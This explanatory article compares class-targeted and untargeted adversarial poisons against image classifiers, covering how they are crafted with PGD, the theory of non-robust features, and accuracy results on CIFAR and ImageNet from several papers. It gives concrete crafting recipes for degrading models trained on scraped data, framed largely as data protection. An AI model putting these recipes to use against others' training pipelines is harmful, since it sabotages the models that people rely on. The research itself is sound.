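# Why class-targeted adversarial poisons outperform untargeted adversarial poisons

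## What is an adversarial poison, and what does "class-targeted" mean?

An adversarial poison is a set of training images altered so that any image classifier trained on them will perform badly. The changes are so small that people hardly notice them. Training goes smoothly, but the classifier fails on ordinary photographs. The poisoner uses a second, already trained network to find tiny changes to each image that flip that network's answer. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions. In the untargeted version, the changes may push each image towards any wrong class. In the class-targeted version, they push every image of a class towards the same wrong class, for instance all cats towards frogs. The class-targeted version often does more damage, especially when there are many classes. The usual explanation is that it gives the new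 model one consistent wrong cue for each class.

### Attacks on a finished model and attacks on its training data

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and outputs a class, such as cat or truck. In supervised learning, a training algorithm uses labelled images to adjust the classifier's many parameters. It tries to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. A poison exploits the fact that the model can lower the loss by using any pixel pattern that goes along with the label "cat", even if the pattern has nothing to do with what cats look like.

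NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attacks on such models by the stage at which they happen. An evasion attack happens after training, when the attacker slightly changes an input so that the model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. The standard way to make one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which computes how the loss responds to each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that helps the attacker, brings any pixel outside the permitted range back into it, and repeats. The attack doesn't change the model, so other inputs are processed normally.

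A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training, and changes the model. NIST uses the term "availability poisoning" when the attack degrades the model's performance on all inputs. An availability poison is therefore altered training data meant to lower a model's accuracy across ordinary test data.

An adversarial poison combines the two kinds of attack. The poisoner makes adversarial examples against one network and passes them on as training data for another. Poisoning this way differs from adversarial training, a defence that also feeds adversarial examples to a model. In that defence, the trainer keeps recomputing the perturbations against the model as it learns, which pushes it to classify correctly everything within a small distance of each image. A poison's perturbations never change, so the model only has to fit those exact images.

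### The threat model

The poisoner takes a training set of image-label pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and releases the pairs $(x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$ instead. The perturbation $\delta_i$ may change every pixel, but it may not change any colour value by more than the perturbation bound ε, usually 4/255 or 8/255, which is four or eight steps up or down on a scale from 0 to 255. The labels stay the same. This is called "clean-label" poisoning because the labels still look correct to a person checking them. For example, a perturbed image of a dog is still labelled "dog".

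Somebody else then trains a new model, the victim, from scratch on the altered images. Fowl and colleagues assume that the poisoner doesn't know the victim's architecture, initial parameters or training routine, and so cannot tailor the perturbations to it. Researchers measure the poison's strength by the victim's clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the victim classifies correctly. Lower accuracy means a stronger poison.

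Some of the assumptions favour the poisoner, though. To make the perturbations, the poisoner needs a network trained on clean data, which Fowl and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. The poisoner can also alter the whole training set, whereas early attacks on simpler models often changed only a small part of it. This second assumption matters a great deal, because in their tests the poisoned images helped the victim very little but did not cancel out the clean ones. When they left a tenth of the training images clean in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and poisoned the rest, the victim reached 85.34% accuracy, compared with 82.30% when it trained on the clean tenth alone.

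Some data owners want to make their data useless to anyone who trains on it without permission. Fowl and colleagues give the example of a social media company that perturbs its users' photographs before publishing them and keeps the originals. Anyone who scrapes the site gets pictures that look normal but are useless for training. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites a technology company that reportedly gathered more than three billion facial images without authorisation for a commercial recognition model, and a growing number of lawsuits between data owners and machine learning companies. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey, notes that lawsuits come after the misuse, while a perturbation has to be added before release. It reverses the usual names, calling the data owner the "protector" and the scraper the "adversary".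 Researchers with this purpose call adversarial poisons "unlearnable examples", which is somewhat misleading because the victim's model fits them easily.

The protection is far from secure, because the owner cannot change the perturbation after release, while a scraper who suspects a poison can respond to it. When Zhu and colleagues used adversarial training on adversarially poisoned CIFAR-10 images, with the same bound of 8/255, accuracy recovered to 82.70%. The same procedure on clean images gave 85.10%, so adversarial training removed almost all of the poison's effect. The scraper's model was still less accurate than one trained normally on clean images, which reached 94.45%.

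### A problem with two levels, and a shortcut

Written out, the aim of an availability poison is

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\theta(\delta)),\,y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big),$$

with every $\delta_i$ inside the bound ε. Here $F$ is the network, $\theta$ its parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of natural images from which the training set came. The part on the right is the victim's training, which looks for parameters that make the loss on the perturbed images small. The part on the left is the poisoner's choice: perturbations such that the parameters coming out of this training have the largest possible loss on clean images. The perturbations influence the left-hand loss only through $\theta(\delta)$, that is, only by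 way of the training run.

One can solve the inner problem exactly for some simple models, but this is infeasible for a deep network. To take a single gradient step on the perturbations, the poisoner would have to unroll an entire training run and differentiate back through all of it, and the next step would need a fresh run. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Fowl and colleagues, one such run meant 100 passes through the training data. Earlier researchers had tried to avoid this computation. Some replaced the full run with a few training steps, which did not work against deep networks. Others tried to make the victim's gradients vanish so that it would stop learning, or trained a separate network to generate the noise, which took five to seven days of GPU time even for simple datasets.

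Adversarial poisoning drops the inner problem. The poisoner trains or downloads one network trained on clean data and freezes its parameters. The poisoner then runs a PGD attack on this frozen network, called the crafting model, once for each training image. For an untargeted poison, the attack raises the crafting model's loss on the true label. For a class-targeted poison, it lowers the loss on a chosen wrong label. Since each image is processed separately, a company that receives photographs day by day can poison them as they arrive.

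This substitution is bold because no theorem connects the two objectives. The original measures a new model's performance on clean images, while the replacement measures an old model's performance on perturbed ones. Training on perturbations that fool the crafting model could in principle have been harmless or even useful. Experiments show that it is very harmful, and that result needs a separate explanation.

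### Two meanings of "targeted"

To make a class-targeted poison, the poisoner first fixes a class mapping $g$, which assigns each true class $y$ a wrong class $g(y)$. The mapping is a permutation that leaves no class in place, so each class is the target for exactly one other. Fowl and colleagues shifted the class numbers by three, which on CIFAR-10 sends cats towards frogs and frogs towards trucks. With an untargeted poison, the poisoner has no such mapping and perturbs each image in whatever way raises the crafting model's loss, so two cats may well end up in different classes.

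An attack matrix shows the difference. Each row represents a true class, and each cell gives the share of that class's perturbed images that the crafting model assigns to the column's class. If a class-targeted attack succeeds, nearly all of each row's images fall in the one cell that $g$ specifies. In an untargeted attack, a row's images may be spread over several cells, or many rows may be concentrated in the same few columns.

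Elsewhere in the field, "targeted poisoning" means something different. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants to change the prediction for one test image from its true class to a class of the attacker's choosing, while leaving all other predictions intact. This attacker also faces a two-level problem, but the outer level contains the loss on that single image instead of the loss on clean images in general. The attacker typically controls about 1% of the training set and, in this paper, knows the victim's architecture and training scheme. The symbol ε also has a different meaning, the share of poisoned samples in the training set.

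A class-targeted poison is an availability poison, just like an untargeted one, because it severely lowers the victim model's overall accuracy. "Target" refers only to the class toward which each perturbation pushes the crafting model's prediction. The poisoner singles out no test image and does not care which wrong predictions the victim makes, as long as there are many. For attacks that do single out a test image, "sample-targeted" would be a clearer name. Those attacks are hard to detect because they barely change overall accuracy, whereas anyone who has clean test images will notice the effect of a class-targeted poison at once.

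### The datasets, and a test with random noise

Most of the measurements that matter for comparing the two poisons were made on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, divided evenly into ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The edition of ImageNet in use comes from a 2012 recognition contest with 1,000 object categories, according to ImageNet (2012). ImageNet's current download page lists 1,281,167 training images, with 732 to 1,300 in each category. Poisoning experiments use another 50,000 validation images, 50 per category, as the test set.

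Chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. A poisoned model can score below chance because it can learn to consistently give the wrong answer for a certain kind of image, while random guesses are sometimes right.

Random noise does far less damage than an adversarial poison of the same size. Fowl and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, with the same bound of 8/255. A ResNet-18, a widely used network with 18 layers, reached 90.52% accuracy after training on the noisy images, against 94.56% on clean ones. Zhu and colleagues later found an even smaller drop with the same architecture, from 94.45% to 94.11%, while an adversarial poison lowered accuracy to 11.21%. The effect of random noise may differ between the two experiments because the noise or the training recipe was not the same.

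So the size of the perturbation cannot be the explanation, and its direction must matter. Fowl and colleagues also count the result against the popular view that adversarial examples cause trouble merely by being unlike any natural image, since noisy images are unlike natural images too. But random noise is unrelated to the label, so this control cannot show whether a poison needs features of a wrong class or whether any regular pattern that correlates with the label would do the same harm.

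### Non-robust features

The wrong-class explanation rests on an idea from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that natural images contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny perturbation can change. They define these for two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary applies the worst permitted perturbation to every image. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. People do not notice such patterns, but training a classifier purely for accuracy does not favor features like ears and tails over them.

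To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images towards a new class and changed their labels to that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. Models trained on it still scored well above chance on clean test images, with 63.3% accuracy when the new class was random and 43.7% when it followed from the true class by a fixed rule, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The 43.7% is more striking because a fixed rule consistently pairs what is visible in the images with the wrong label, yet the models learned enough from the perturbations to classify real photographs.

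Not every adversarial example carries such information. Ilyas and colleagues cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that fools a model without giving a new one anything useful to learn. But when the information is present, an adversarial poison pairs it with the wrong label. The poisoner makes the same sort of image but keeps its original label, so patterns typical of frogs appear in thousands of pictures labeled "cat".

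## How is each kind of poison made?

The two kinds of poison come out of almost the same computation, and a poisoner can switch between them by changing one label and one sign. Call the frozen parameters of the crafting model $\theta^*$. For an untargeted poison, Fowl and colleagues search for the perturbations that maximise the crafting model's loss on the true labels:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\big).$$

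For a class-targeted poison, they minimise the loss on the wrong labels that the class mapping assigns:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big).$$

In both cases, every $\delta_i$ must stay within the bound ε. Raising the loss on "dog" lowers the probability that the crafting model assigns to "dog", and the lost probability may go to any other class. Lowering the loss on "truck" raises the probability of "truck" specifically.

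Fowl and colleagues choose each target class by adding three to the original class number, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and numbers that run past the end start again from zero. On CIFAR-10 this maps airplanes to cats, automobiles to deer, birds to dogs, cats to frogs, deer to horses, dogs to ships, frogs to trucks, horses to airplanes, ships to automobiles and trucks to birds. The rule ignores what the classes look like. In ImageNet's usual numbering many dog breeds are neighbours, so Chihuahuas are mapped to Pekinese. The shift does not have to be three. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, write the target as $y+K$ and set $K=1$ in their own poisons.

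### The attack, step by step

The poisoner solves either problem with PGD. The attack usually starts from random noise. In the version that *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library, implements, each colour value first moves by a random amount between −ε and ε. Backpropagation through the crafting model then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which the poisoner uses to update the perturbation:

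$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta^*),\,y)\big)$$

$$\text{class-targeted:}\quad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\big(\delta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta^*),\,g(y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so each colour value moves up or down by α. Clipping then keeps each value within ε of its original. With ε = 8/255, a colour value that starts at 120 must stay between 112 and 128, so if a step takes it to 129, clipping returns it to 128.

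These rules are older than adversarial poisoning. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, used them without the random start to fool trained models. They set α to 1 on the 0–255 scale. With that α and a bound of 8/255, a colour value can cross its whole permitted range in 16 steps. In a longer attack, the remaining steps change which values are raised and which are lowered, because the best direction for one pixel depends on how the others have changed.

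Fowl and colleagues run 250 steps. They also use differentiable data augmentation, a technique from *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), a paper about changing a model's prediction for one chosen test image. People who train image classifiers usually shift, crop and mirror the pictures at random to add variety. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions might stop working if the picture shifts slightly. So at each crafting step, the poisoner applies a random shift and crop, and possibly a mirror flip, to the perturbed image, resamples the result to the original resolution, and feeds it to the crafting model. Since the gradient can pass back through the cropping and resampling, the poisoner still learns how to change the pixels of the original. Over many steps, the perturbation has to work for many different crops.

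Including augmentation when crafting the poison strengthens it only slightly. Fowl and colleagues made untargeted poisons with signed Adam, an optimiser that takes steps of equal size, as PGD does, but chooses their direction from a running average of past gradients. A ResNet-18 trained on the poison reached 6.17% clean test accuracy when the crafting included augmentation and 6.96% when it didn't. With plain PGD and augmentation, accuracy was 6.25%, so the choice of optimiser hardly mattered for this model.

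Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the crafting model for every image. The 250 steps therefore take roughly as much compute as 250 passes through the training data, or two and a half of the 100-pass training runs in the CIFAR-10 experiments. This is less compute than the two-level problem requires, but crafting can still take a long time. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, needed about 11 hours to make the class-targeted poison for CIFAR-10, compared with 41 seconds for their own method, which replaces the deep crafting model with a linear classifier. For ImageNet, the code that Fowl and colleagues released splits the training set into 52 portions, each of which can take one to three days on a graphics card.

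### Where the perturbed images end up

The untargeted objective doesn't name a wrong class, but the crafting model's own probabilities favour some wrong classes over others. To see how, look at what each objective does to the logits, the scores $z_j$ that the network computes for the classes before it turns them into probabilities. The softmax function does the conversion:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

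The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label. For a label $y$ that gives $\mathcal{L} = -z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, and differentiating with respect to logit $j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the label's own class and 0 for every other class.

Suppose that a crafting model with only four classes looks at a picture of a dog and gives "dog" a probability of 0.90, "cat" 0.07, "horse" 0.02 and "truck" 0.01. An untargeted attack follows the gradient of the loss on "dog" upwards. A class-targeted attack whose mapping sends dogs to trucks follows the gradient of the loss on "truck" downwards. Their effects on the logits, up to the step size, are:

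| Class | Probability | Untargeted step | Step targeted at truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog (true class) | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| cat | 0.07 | +0.07 | −0.07 |
| horse | 0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| truck | 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.99 |

In the untargeted column, each wrong class's logit rises in proportion to the probability the class already has. "Cat" gets seven times as much of a push as "truck" because the picture looked more like a cat to begin with. This gap grows as the logits change. If they move by ten times the amounts in the table, the probabilities become 0.65 for "dog", 0.28 for "cat", 0.05 for "horse" and 0.02 for "truck", and the next push towards "cat" is almost thirteen times the push towards "truck". The wrong class that starts with the highest probability therefore tends to win. For another dog photograph, perhaps of a tall dog in a field, that class may be "horse".

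In the class-targeted column, the upward push does not follow this ranking. "Truck" gets nearly all of it although it started last, and "cat" goes down because it competes with "truck". The same happens for every dog in the training set, whichever other class it resembled at the start.

The table only gives a tendency, because the attack changes pixels rather than logits, and one pixel affects many logits at once. By the chain rule, the gradient for a pixel is the sum over all classes of $(p_j - \mathbf{1}[j=y])$ times the effect of that pixel on logit $j$. If small pixel changes raise the "horse" logit much more easily than the "cat" logit, an untargeted attack may end at "horse" even though "cat" started with the higher logit.

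Both attacks also push "dog" down. Ignoring signs, "dog" accounts for half of the total movement in the untargeted column and about 45% in the class-targeted column. These shares matter more than the raw numbers because the sign function makes the pixel step the same size whether the gradient is big or small. So an untargeted poison consistently weakens the evidence for the true class in every image, even after the prediction has flipped. As the probability of "dog" approaches zero, its entry in the untargeted column approaches −1, the strongest push the formula allows. In a class-targeted attack, the pressure on "dog" fades once "truck" has taken over, and the steps go towards raising "truck" above the classes that still have some probability. Any explanation of the class-targeted advantage has to account for this consistency in the untargeted poison.

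### The starting point and similar classes

When two classes have similar probabilities, the random noise at the start of an untargeted attack can determine which one the attack reaches. If "cat" has a probability of 0.04 and "horse" 0.03, the noise may reverse their order, and the attack then widens the new gap. Fowl and colleagues observed this dependence on the starting perturbation in untargeted attacks. A class-targeted attack can also start from different noise, but its target class stays the same.

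In the notes to their code for *adversarial poisons*, Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues describe untargeted crafting as more brittle than class-targeted crafting, with results that depend much more on the starting perturbation. They recommend random seeds that have worked well and offer one of their best untargeted datasets for download. A published accuracy for an untargeted poison may therefore reflect a favourable start, which would make the method look stronger than it is on an average run. The code can also restart the attack from fresh noise. According to the notes, using a single start saves time but may weaken the poison. Wang and colleagues made an untargeted version of their own poison only for CIFAR-10 because they considered the procedure unstable.

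With a thousand classes, the class closest to the true one is often very similar to it. Kurakin and colleagues complained that untargeted attacks on ImageNet produced uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They instead pushed each image towards the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, which could turn a dog into an airplane. This attack is targeted, but it isn't class-targeted in the sense used for poisons, because two images from the same class can have different targets.

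In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) collected 289,244 cases in which an adversarial example made for one network also fooled another. In 71% of them, the second network chose a class that had been among its top five for the unaltered picture. Of the cases that started from pictures of canines, 85% ended in another canine class. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so if all wrong classes were equally likely, the figure would be about 13%.

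This is indirect evidence about untargeted poisons. Ozbulak and colleagues allowed changes of up to 38/255 in their PGD attack, almost five times the usual bound for a poison. They also pushed their images towards a selected class and recorded how other networks classified them, whereas an attack matrix records the crafting model's predictions. Still, the results agree with the logit calculation. Images tend to move into neighbouring classes unless the attack keeps them on a particular target, and on ImageNet an image has many neighbouring classes.

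### Which crafting choices matter

Fowl and colleagues varied the poisoning method one part at a time to see what the damage depends on. These tests concern untargeted poisons. A workshop version of the paper, *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), reports the same figures and gives only the untargeted objective in its method section. All results below are for CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255 and a ResNet-18 as the victim. Unless otherwise noted in the row, the crafting model was also a ResNet-18 and the attack was PGD with 250 steps.

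| Change to the recipe | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 6.25% |
| 100 steps | 9.87% |
| 50 steps | 16.53% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 48.40% |
| fast gradient sign method | 76.35% |
| feature explosion | 83.26% |
| crafted on ResNet-50 | 9.71% |
| crafted on a simple ConvNet | 10.05% |
| crafted on MobileNetV2 | 12.42% |
| crafted on VGG19 | 18.53% |

More steps make a stronger poison throughout this range. The fast gradient sign method fits this pattern, since it takes only one large step along the gradient of the loss, up to the perturbation limit, and produces a weak poison. The victim's accuracy is 76.35%, though this is still well below the 90.52% it reaches after training on random noise.

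Further steps help even after the crafting model misclassifies the image. This may be because cross-entropy on the true label has no upper limit, so the attack can keep strengthening the wrong-class pattern. Augmentation may also contribute, because each step uses only one random crop and a perturbation needs many steps before it works in most crops. The ablations don't separate these two effects.

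The Carlini-Wagner loss works directly on the logits, raising the strongest wrong class until it overtakes the true one. This seems like a more deliberate version of the untargeted attack, but the resulting poison was surprisingly weak against the ResNet-18, which kept 48.40% accuracy. Results varied greatly between victims, and a GoogLeNet fell to 19.25% on the same kind of poison. One possible reason for the weakness is that the loss stops changing once the wrong class leads by a set margin, at least in the common form that Ozbulak and colleagues use. Past that margin, the attack would have no gradient to follow, whereas cross-entropy would still provide one.

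Feature explosion makes the numbers in the network's internal representation of the image as large as possible, without regard to any class. It disturbs the crafting model but barely works as a poison. A perturbation apparently has to move the image in a direction related to the classes to do serious damage.

The choice of crafting network matters less than the loss, as long as the network was trained in the ordinary way. Copying the victim's architecture doesn't help much either, which is convenient for a poisoner who doesn't know what the victim will use. A VGG19 victim reached 20.88% accuracy on poisons made with another VGG19 but only 10.98% on poisons made with a ResNet-18. A MobileNetV2 victim reached 9.60% on poisons made with its own architecture and 6.11% on the ResNet-18 poisons.

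When Fowl and colleagues crafted the poison with an adversarially trained model, it was weak, and the victim still reached 81.79% accuracy. One possible explanation is that the damage comes from non-robust features. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small perturbations, so its gradients give the poisoner little guidance towards those features. A simpler explanation is that a robust network is harder to fool within the same perturbation bound, so fewer of the images may have crossed into a wrong class. We can't tell from the accuracy alone which explanation is correct.

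All these poisons were untargeted, so the table doesn't show how many steps a class-targeted poison needs, or whether a class-targeted version of the Carlini-Wagner loss would fail in the same way.

### The earlier test with 20 steps

Before Fowl and colleagues' work, there was evidence that adversarial examples made poor poisons. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested "error-maximising noise", another name for an untargeted adversarial poison. They generated separate noise for each image by running 20 steps of PGD against a pre-trained ResNet-18, with a bound of 8/255, and concluded that the noise could not stop a network from learning. They instead proposed error-minimising noise, which lowers the loss on the true label so that the network seems to have nothing left to learn from the image.

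Twenty steps was a reasonable number to try because it is often enough to make a finished model predict wrongly, which is all an ordinary attack needs to do. A poison's pattern must be strong enough for a new network to learn it during training and rely on it. In their review of earlier work, Liu and colleagues attribute the change in findings to the number of steps, since 20-step examples fail to mislead networks during training while 250-step examples succeed. In the workshop comparison by Fowl and colleagues, the untargeted poison with 250 steps outperformed error-minimising noise, reducing a ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25%, compared with 19.93% for the noise.

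The number of steps probably explains most of the difference, because accuracy falls steadily between 50 and 250 steps. But even the shortest PGD attack in that series lowers the victim's accuracy to 16.53%, so the series doesn't show how a 20-step poison made with the same recipe would have done. The step size and the random start may also have differed between the two groups, and untargeted poisons are sensitive to the start.

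## How much accuracy does each poison remove?

On ImageNet, a class-targeted poison removes nearly all of the victim's accuracy, while an untargeted one removes less than half. On CIFAR-10, the class-targeted poison is clearly stronger at the smaller perturbation bound, and the two are about equal at the larger one. These results come from Fowl and colleagues (2021). In the table below, the victim is always a ResNet-18 trained on a fully poisoned training set, and the mapping shifts the class numbers by three. Brackets show the drop from clean accuracy in percentage points, and the last column shows how much further the class-targeted poison lowers accuracy.

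| Dataset and clean accuracy | Bound | Untargeted | Class-targeted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 66.56% | 4/255 | 45.07% (21.49) | 3.57% (62.99) | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, 66.56% | 8/255 | 36.63% (29.93) | 1.45% (65.11) | 35.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 94.56% | 4/255 | 40.14% (54.42) | 23.79% (70.77) | 16.35 |
| CIFAR-10, 94.56% | 8/255 | 6.25% (88.31) | 7.25% (87.31) | −1.00 |

On ImageNet, doubling the perturbation does not make up for the lack of a fixed target. The class-targeted poison at 4/255 leaves the victim with about a tenth of the accuracy that the untargeted poison leaves at 8/255. A model trained on the untargeted poison still picks the right one of 1,000 categories 36.63% of the time, so it has learned a lot and the data is poorly protected. The class-targeted poison reduces accuracy to 1.45%, which is about 15 times chance but useless in practice. Fowl and colleagues also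 report 1.57% from a 40-epoch training run, so the collapse doesn't seem to depend on one training schedule.

The one-point difference on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 means little, because accuracy varies by almost five points with the choice of victim architecture. Fowl and colleagues trained four other architectures on the untargeted poison and measured accuracies of 6.11% for MobileNetV2, 7.03% for GoogLeNet, 7.16% for DenseNet121 and 10.98% for VGG19. The class-targeted poison does better than the untargeted one on some architectures and worse on others. Nearly all of these accuracies are below the 10% expected by chance, so neither poison has much accuracy left to remove.

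Accuracy can fall below chance, though. Wang and colleagues tested a later poison, made with several training checkpoints of the crafting model instead of one, that reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.3%. One of the two simpler poisons could therefore have clearly outperformed the other at 8/255, but neither did.

### How reliable are the untargeted figures?

Fowl and colleagues say that their untargeted figures come from one of their better poisoned datasets and that other untargeted runs did much worse. An average untargeted run would probably have left the victim with more accuracy. That would widen the class-targeted poison's lead at 4/255 and could easily turn its one-point deficit at 8/255 into a lead.

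The published error margins don't appear to cover the variation between separate attempts to craft the poison. For the untargeted CIFAR-10 results, they are only 0.12 to 0.27 points, far too small to include runs that did "much worse". They presumably measure the variation among victims trained on the same poisoned dataset. Measuring the instability would require crafting the poison many times from different random starts and training victims on each version.

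The ImageNet figures have no error margins. Repeating the crafting would take 52 to 156 days on a single graphics card, so each figure may rest on one run. An unlucky start could have made the untargeted poison look weaker than it usually is, but a better start would have to remove another 35 points of accuracy to close the gap at 8/255. That seems unlikely, since doubling the bound removed only 8.44 points.

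The class-targeted result is also somewhat uncertain because Fowl and colleagues tried only one label shift. On ImageNet, a shift of three maps many dog breeds to other dog breeds, and a permutation that paired less similar classes might produce a stronger or weaker poison. Their experiments show that one fixed mapping beats the untargeted attack by a wide margin, but not how much that margin varies between mappings.

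### A repeat of the class-targeted poison

Fowl and colleagues released only the untargeted version of their CIFAR-10 poison, so Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) regenerated the class-targeted version with the original code for *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*. A ResNet-18 trained on the regenerated poison for 100 epochs ended at 8.15% accuracy.

The later paper describes its version as slightly less effective than the original, for which it gives 6.25%. That is the untargeted figure, and the correct one for this comparison is 7.25%, so the repeat came within one percentage point of the original result. The mix-up is surprising because four people worked on both papers, and it could mislead readers who take 6.25% as the strength of a class-targeted poison.

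In the same experiments, class-targeted poisons still needed a long attack to be effective. The victim kept 61.84% accuracy with 10 attack steps, 11.59% with 100, and 8.15% with 250. At both 100 and 250 steps, the victim kept about two points more accuracy than with Fowl and colleagues' untargeted poisons made with the same number of steps. The victims in the two papers followed different training schedules, which could account for a difference of that size.

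Sandoval-Segura and colleagues object to judging poisons only by accuracy at the end of training. Their victim model's accuracy peaked at 57.30% around the eighth epoch, then collapsed. A scraper with some clean test images could keep the model from that peak. The researchers give no matching curve for an untargeted poison, so it is unclear which type of poison would leave a scraper who stops early with a more accurate model.

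### Later comparisons

The most informative later comparison comes from CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10, at the same resolution, but 100 classes. Wang and colleagues tested both poisons on the two datasets in 2024. They also tested both versions of their own variant, which uses much stronger augmentation (crops of varying scale, colour changes and conversion to grey) both while training the crafting model and while attacking it. Liu, Backes and Zhang crafted this variant again for the 2024 revision of *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023). All results below are for a ResNet-18 and a bound of 8/255.

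| Source and date | Dataset and clean accuracy | Crafting augmentation | Untargeted | Class-targeted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 95.5% | ordinary | 9.6% (85.9) | 9.5% (86.0) | 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-100, 77.4% | ordinary | 42.7% (34.7) | 3.2% (74.2) | 39.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 95.5% | strong | 29.7% (65.8) | 9.2% (86.3) | 20.5 |
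| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 94.59% | strong | 35.60% (58.99) | 10.44% (84.15) | 25.16 |

The first row again shows a tie on CIFAR-10. The second shows a gap on CIFAR-100 almost as large as the one on ImageNet, even though CIFAR-100 images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The class-targeted advantage therefore does not require high resolution or a large training set. The untargeted poison left the victim with 55% of its clean accuracy on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet at 8/255, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10 in Wang and colleagues' test and 7% in the original test.

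The number of classes is the most obvious thing CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have in common, but they also have fewer training images per class than CIFAR-10 (500 and at most 1,300, compared with 5,000). Networks trained on clean data, including the crafting model, are also less accurate on these two datasets. One could separate these factors by merging the classes of a many-class dataset in stages, keeping the images the same, and crafting both poisons at each stage.

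Because untargeted crafting is unstable, the 42.7% could also be the result of a bad start. Wang and colleagues average their results over three evaluations with different random seeds, but they describe these evaluations as following crafting, so the average wouldn't reveal a bad start. One good reason to think the poison was sound is that the same untargeted CIFAR-100 images did more harm than the class-targeted ones to models that learned their features without labels. The perturbations were evidently strong, though not in a way that disrupted ordinary supervised training.

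### What stronger augmentation does to the comparison

Strong augmentation during crafting opens a gap on CIFAR-10 where there had been none. It left the class-targeted result almost unchanged, at 9.2% instead of 9.5%, but raised the accuracy under the untargeted poison from 9.6% to 29.7%. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller bounds and other victims, always with poisons crafted on a ResNet-18:

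| Victim | Bound | Untargeted | Class-targeted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2/255 | 75.6% | 50.7% | 24.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 58.5% | 19.7% | 38.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 6/255 | 44.2% | 12.3% | 31.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 29.7% | 9.2% | 20.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 33.2% | 8.9% | 24.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8/255 | 37.5% | 10.4% | 27.1 |
| VGG-19 | 8/255 | 43.5% | 10.7% | 32.8 |
| MobileNet v2 | 8/255 | 27.8% | 12.1% | 15.7 |

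The class-targeted poison removes more accuracy in every row. The gap is widest at 4/255, then narrows because the class-targeted poison has already removed most of the accuracy while the untargeted one keeps improving. The ordinary CIFAR-10 poisons may follow the same pattern at a lower level. They are 16 points apart at 4/255, and the untargeted poison has caught up by 8/255. If so, the tie at 8/255 mainly reflects how easy ten-class images are to poison when perturbations can be that large.

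Wang and colleagues moved each class by one place instead of three and still found a clear advantage for class-targeted poisons, which slightly eases the worry about relying on a single label shift. They also changed the augmentation, so these figures can't be used to compare the two shifts directly.

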